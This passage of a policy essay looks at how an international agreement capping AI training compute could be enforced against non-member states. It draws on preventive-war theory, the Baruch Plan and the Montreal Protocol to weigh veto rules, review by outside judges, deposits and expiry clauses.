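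Members could also use a shared danger as an excuse to pressure outsiders for other reasons. If any large training run might end in catastrophe, a member can describe almost any action against an outsider as self-defence. The objection is somewhat weaker when the danger is real, but it applies in full when the danger is only a pretext, and the outsider may be unable to tell which is the case.

### The opposite charge

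Dodge and Hochberg argued in July 2026 that a treaty would weaken the United States and help China. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They say courts and agencies would make American and allied companies more or less obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the limits in the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet behaviour in the Cold War. They also say that a state that obeys a ban stops learning about the forbidden technology, while one that cheats keeps learning.

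Their other argument is that China is behind, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it secretly speeds up. Daley reaches a related conclusion without assuming that anyone cheats. He writes that if a lead in AI could become permanent, a government that was ahead would have no incentive to accept monitoring, though one that was behind might welcome it.

If Dodge and Hochberg are right, the first premise fails for the United States, because the United States would give up an advantage that China kept. But their case depends on China being able to hide large training runs, and they overstate how easy that is. They write that chip use, trained models, talent and electricity are unsuited to inspection or ceilings. They are persuasive about talent and about models, which fit on a few disks. But Daley notes that a frontier training cluster needs thousands of chips, a large power supply and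 a fragile supply chain, all of which leave traces.

Dodge and Hochberg's examples also count against their own policy. They cite alleged chip smuggling through Singapore, Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through American cloud services, and Chinese customers reaching OpenAI's models through Microsoft after OpenAI had banned them. All three are ways around controls that the United States or its companies imposed without China's consent. Dodge and Hochberg respond that Washington should enforce the controls much more strictly, including on chips already abroad, but this would require much of the tracking that a treaty needs.

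They also don't show that China wants the treaty they fear. They say it strongly prefers arms control for AI, but the Chinese plan they cite is about cooperation and regulation, and WAICO's stated aim is AI's "healthy, orderly development". Neither is a proposal to cap training. They read WAICO as a way for Beijing to write the rules and spread technology to its friends, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s ended up helping some countries build bombs. They may be right, but spreading technology is the opposite of what a compute agreement would do.

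American and Chinese critics thus each expect the other side to gain from a negotiated slowdown, but they have different arrangements in mind. Global Times was attacking a slowdown that came after years of chip denial, while Dodge and Hochberg were attacking one that China would join and then ignore. Lee's explanation is that both governments want to make sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them". An agreement that gave both governments that assurance would still leave other states exposed to coercion. Even if China cheated, as Dodge and Hochberg expect, it would keep its vote on what a Malaysian university may train.

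## When is pressure on outsiders justified, and what could limit it?

An agreement can be justified even if it leaves Malaysia open to coercion. The police coerce drunk drivers, and hardly anyone objects, because a drunk driver endangers people who never agreed to the risk. Supporters of a compute agreement can make the same case for pressuring a state that trains dangerous AI, whether or not that state has joined.

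### The argument from imposed risk

The argument for pressure starts from the principle that nobody may expose others to a serious risk of death without their consent. A state that tried to build superintelligence before anyone could control it would be doing this to everyone on earth. People may use necessary and proportionate pressure to stop someone from endangering them, so other states may use such pressure to make this state stop. Its sovereignty is a weak objection, because the danger would extend beyond its borders.

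On this view, it does not matter that the state never accepted the treaty, because it already had a duty not to endanger others. But the treaty's members have the same duty. If a US-led coalition cut off Malaysia's chips while continuing to train larger models itself, it would be imposing on Malaysians the risk it claimed to be preventing, and Malaysia would have no way to stop the coalition.

Another difficulty is that a government comparing expected deaths could justify a strike on almost any suspicion, because the stakes are so large. Suppose an air strike on a data centre would kill 1,000 people, and extinction would kill 8 billion. The strike then saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in eight million. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so states need a rule that would sometimes forbid an attack.

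### Luban's limits on preventive war

The American legal philosopher David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), looked for such a rule after the United States invaded Iraq. A state starts a preventive war to head off a threat that is not yet imminent. Supporters of preventive war say waiting only means fighting the same war later, on worse terms.

Following the political theorist Michael Walzer, Luban judged this doctrine by what would happen if most states followed it most of the time. He thought there would be far too many wars. India and Pakistan could each claim a right to attack the other, and so could the two superpowers during the Cold War. Governments would rely on predictions that reasonable people disagree about and frightened leaders make badly. Governments could also exaggerate threats on purpose, but Luban gave this less weight because the other problems arise even when governments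 are honest.

The doctrine would also make rivals more dangerous to each other. *Preemption, Prevention and Predation* (Shue 2005) describes this as a vicious circle. While states generally do not strike first, each can safely wait, which makes it safe for the others to wait too. Once striking first is allowed, each has more reason to fear an attack and therefore more reason to launch one. Shue makes an exception for enemies who would attack whatever anyone else did, but few governments with AI projects are like that. A rule that let any of them bomb the others' data centres would encourage them to hide their own, or to strike first.

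Luban would still allow preventive war against a rogue state, by which he means a militaristic state with an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing ability to threaten others. He adds three conditions:

- Only the likely victim may start the war. An Iraq that was building nuclear weapons might have justified an attack by Iran or Israel, but not by the United States.
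- The threat must be to people's lives and basic rights. If a threat to prosperity were enough, Japan could have justified its attack on Pearl Harbor.
- "The gravity of the threats must arise from the intentions of the target state." Otherwise states could go to war over toxic waste or greenhouse gases that drift across a border.

The condition about intentions would rule out many of the strikes that the MIRI draft allows. Many governments that broke the training limits would intend no harm, and the MIRI team mainly fears that developers will lose control of AI, not that they will attack anyone with it. Luban accepts that an accident kills people just as surely as an attack does, but he keeps the condition because too many wars would be permissible without it. The condition about victims would not restrain any state, because if superintelligence endangers everyone, every state is a likely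 victim.

Luban also warns against adding up small risks over time. If the chance of an attack is 10% a year, the chance of at least one attack within 16 years is more than 80%. He argues that such an attack is still not imminent, because a yearly chance of 10% suggests that the enemy does not currently intend to attack. Parties to a compute agreement that lasted for decades could make the same mistake. A 2% yearly chance that some outsider loses control of its AI becomes a 45% chance over 30 years, even if no particular outsider is doing anything dangerous now.

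Most of the pressure under a compute agreement would fall well short of war, and milder pressure requires less evidence. A coalition that wrongly refuses chips to a harmless country can resume sales and pay compensation, but it cannot bring back technicians killed in a mistaken strike. If the members accept the same limits, a modest but real risk seems enough to justify refusing advanced chips to a state that rejects inspection. Cutting off ordinary trade hurts people who have no part in any AI project, so it requires much stronger evidence. A strike requires the strongest evidence, and it is hard to see how anyone could get it before a training run had finished.

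### Who should judge?

The states with the most chips are best placed to apply pressure, and they gain when others have fewer. This conflict of interest is a reason to have someone else check their warnings, though it does not make the warnings false.

Scholars disagree even about what traditional just war theory permits. *Preventive war is wrong*, a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) comment on recent attacks on Iran, follows the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius in accepting defence against an attack that is under way or imminent, but not against one that is merely possible. *Preventive War* (2010), a blog summary of an article by the philosopher Whitley Kaufman, reports that he instead lists Grotius among the thinkers who supported preventive war with some caveats. Kaufman himself would permit it only if the UN Security Council authorised it.

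In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a procedure to make decisions about preventive force more trustworthy. A government that wanted to use such force would first make a contract with a diverse group of states and present its evidence to the Security Council. It would also agree to let an impartial body review its decision afterwards, comparing its claims with the facts and judging whether its actions had been proportionate. If the body found the use of force unjustified, the government would face sanctions. If the body found it justified, the states that had opposed it could face sanctions instead. Both sides would therefore have a reason to be careful about the evidence.

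A powerful state might refuse to pay a penalty. Buchanan and Keohane therefore suggest that it deposit assets beforehand, as in the settlement of the American hostage crisis with Iran in 1981. They also suggest that the Security Council agree in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. If the Council blocked the use of force, the government could take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which would have its own reviews.

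A deposit and outside judges would improve the reviews in the MIRI draft, where the United States and China could apparently block findings against themselves. Falling back on a coalition of democracies would be a poor fit for an agreement led by the United States and China, because the coalition would exclude China.

Reviews would also work less well for AI than for conventional threats. After the invasion of Iraq, investigators could search the country for weapons of mass destruction, and they did not find the large stocks the American government had described. If a coalition bombs a data centre during a training run, reviewers can count the chips and may recover the code, but they can't find out whether anyone would have lost control of the finished model.

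### The Baruch Plan and the veto

Disagreement over who should authorise enforcement helped to defeat the first plan for controlling nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented *The Baruch Plan* (1946) to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, from the raw materials onwards, and license and inspect the rest. It would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

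Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. Baruch wanted to remove that veto for atomic offences. He warned that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might produce a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he said. In principle, the change would also have exposed the United States to punishment.

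The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan that October as a device for preserving the American atomic monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. His government wanted a treaty banning atomic weapons first and detailed controls later. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, called the American proposals "one-sided" and contrary to the Charter, according to the UN Security Council's record for 14 February 1947. He complained that the United States had put off the ban indefinitely by requiring a whole system of controls first. In March, according to the press report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he added that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs.

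The commission had adopted the plan on 30 December 1946 by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. That vote helps to explain why Moscow wanted to keep its veto. Since ten of the commission's twelve members supported the American plan, the Soviet government could expect to lose votes on punishment too. The United States could expect to win those votes, so it risked much less by giving up its own veto.

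The Soviet objection was reasonable, but it may not have been the real obstacle. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. The United States also had reasons to insist on its own order of steps. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, Washington would not surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls because it saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe.

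If each great power has a veto over enforcement, only states without a great-power protector can expect to be punished. Removing the veto creates a different problem, because whichever power can gather a majority may then use the rules against its rival. MIRI's draft keeps the veto for the United States and China, so in practice the coalition could act only against other countries.

### Pressure that most states accepted

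In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, states agreed to phase down chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The parties had to stop importing these chemicals from outsiders within a year of the treaty taking effect, and a 1990 amendment also banned exports to them. These rules discouraged companies from moving production to countries that had not joined. But the parties could exempt an outsider that was already obeying the limits.

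Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out and asked for money. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund through which richer states would cover poorer states' costs of switching to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Richer and poorer states have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee. The 1990 amendment also changed the voting rules so that a vote to tighten the limits needs a majority of each group.

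*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that 197 states have ratified the protocol and none has withdrawn. The trade limits were coercive, since they made outsiders worse off and ended for any outsider that complied. China and India, which had objected strongly to nuclear treaties, joined this one once it offered them enough. They bargained before joining, which is better evidence that they gained something than membership alone.

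The Montreal Protocol was easier to accept than a compute agreement would be. Rich countries had caused most of the damage and made the first cuts, and scientists could measure the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Manufacturers also developed substitutes, so a country that gave up ozone-depleting chemicals could still have refrigerators. A country that gives up large training runs has no other way to produce its own frontier models. A compute agreement could copy the protocol's fund and voting rule, but it would have to offer much more to make up for that loss.

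### Safeguards for a compute agreement

Open accession would let any state join on published terms, and no founder could veto its entry or add conditions of its own. This weakens the premise that strong members will exploit their advantage. Washington could not, for example, require Malaysia to stop dealing with Chinese companies as a condition of joining. As in the Montreal Protocol, members could also supply outsiders that obey the limits and admit inspectors, which would suit Taiwan. However, a state might join, stock up on chips and leave. The MIRI draft prevents this by making departing members give up their chips. A milder solution would be to deliver chips in instalments as the state passes inspections.

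If the founders accept the same limits as everyone else, they do not keep all of the capability that matters. A training ceiling would not close the gap in chips, however, so the limits would have to cover chips too. Equal limits would also leave the founders knowing less. Baruch wanted the international authority he proposed to have the sole right to research atomic explosives, because only the best-informed agency could tell dangerous work from harmless work. If the United States and China stopped frontier AI research, their inspectors would gradually become worse at recognising a dangerous project abroad. A joint laboratory could keep them informed, but it would give its members an advantage unless other states could take part.

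Sharing compute would give outsiders more means to resist pressure. If the members set aside 1% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips for 150 countries, each country would get about 1,350. If those chips were as fast as an H100, they could reach MIRI's ceiling in about three weeks, so inspectors would have to supervise their use. If the chips stayed in American or Chinese data centres, the hosts would also have a new way to coerce a country, by threatening to switch off its access. Placing the chips in many countries, as Baruch wanted to do with atomic plants, would reduce that danger but make it easier for a host government to seize them.

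The members could promise to use their advantage only to enforce the limits, much as nuclear powers have given security assurances to states without nuclear weapons. This promise addresses the premise about exploitation most directly. The agreement could list the demands that members may attach to chip sales, such as admitting inspectors or stopping a training run, and treat any other demand as a breach. However, outsiders could then dispute every refusal to sell, which would slow enforcement. Members could also break the promise, so Buchanan and Keohane's idea of a deposit would be useful. A government that had deposited $10 billion and faced a 30% chance of losing it for a breach would expect to lose $3 billion. That might deter petty misuse, but not a demand the government valued at $20 billion.

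If members needed collective authorisation before pressuring outsiders, the agreement could leave them with less power over outsiders than they have now. The United States, for example, would have to give up its freedom to restrict chip sales on its own. This safeguard weakens the premise that the treaty adds to its members' power. Its main drawback is delay, since an outsider with a large cluster could pass MIRI's ceiling before most councils reached a decision.

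The rules could be stricter for measures that would do more harm if used by mistake. One government could suspend chip deliveries for 30 days on its own authority. A longer ban would need a majority of the states with many chips and a majority of those with few, similar to the Montreal Protocol's voting rule for tighter limits. Military force would also need the Security Council's approval. A coalition that followed these rules would sometimes act too late, which could be disastrous if the MIRI team is right about the danger. Without the rules, outsiders would have to trust the United States and China not to abuse their power.

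### Review and expiry

An expiry date limits how long an agreement can add to its members' power. Finke examines how a limit on training compute should end, assuming that China and the NATO countries have signed but some states less able to develop frontier AI have not. Finke expects the signatories to press those states to join, because the danger would affect all of humanity. Finke also surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of them sets conditions for the whole treaty to end because it has achieved its purpose.

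Finke compares seven approaches to relaxing the limits by four criteria: how accurately each tracks the real danger, how easily states can verify that its condition has been met, how much sovereignty it leaves them, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but the danger may not have passed when it expires. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness for AI tracks the danger more accurately but is harder to verify.

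Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit, and these would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

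If an extension needs every party's consent, the founders could not keep the limits in place indefinitely over other members' objections. Outsiders would have no say in the conditions, but they would also benefit if the restrictions ended. However, developers could stockpile chips during the last year, and an outsider under pressure might hold out for five years instead of joining. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide if unanimity seems unlikely. That would stop a single reluctant member from blocking an extension, but it would probably give control back to the founders.

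The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which an outsider acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time it finished. This assumes a limit close to what one large American data centre contributes to a frontier training run today. MIRI's limit is so much lower that Finke's reasoning would require a far shorter notice period, but the MIRI draft requires a year.

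Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. With the clause, one outsider's data centre could lead members to withdraw, which gives the remaining members another reason to pressure that outsider.
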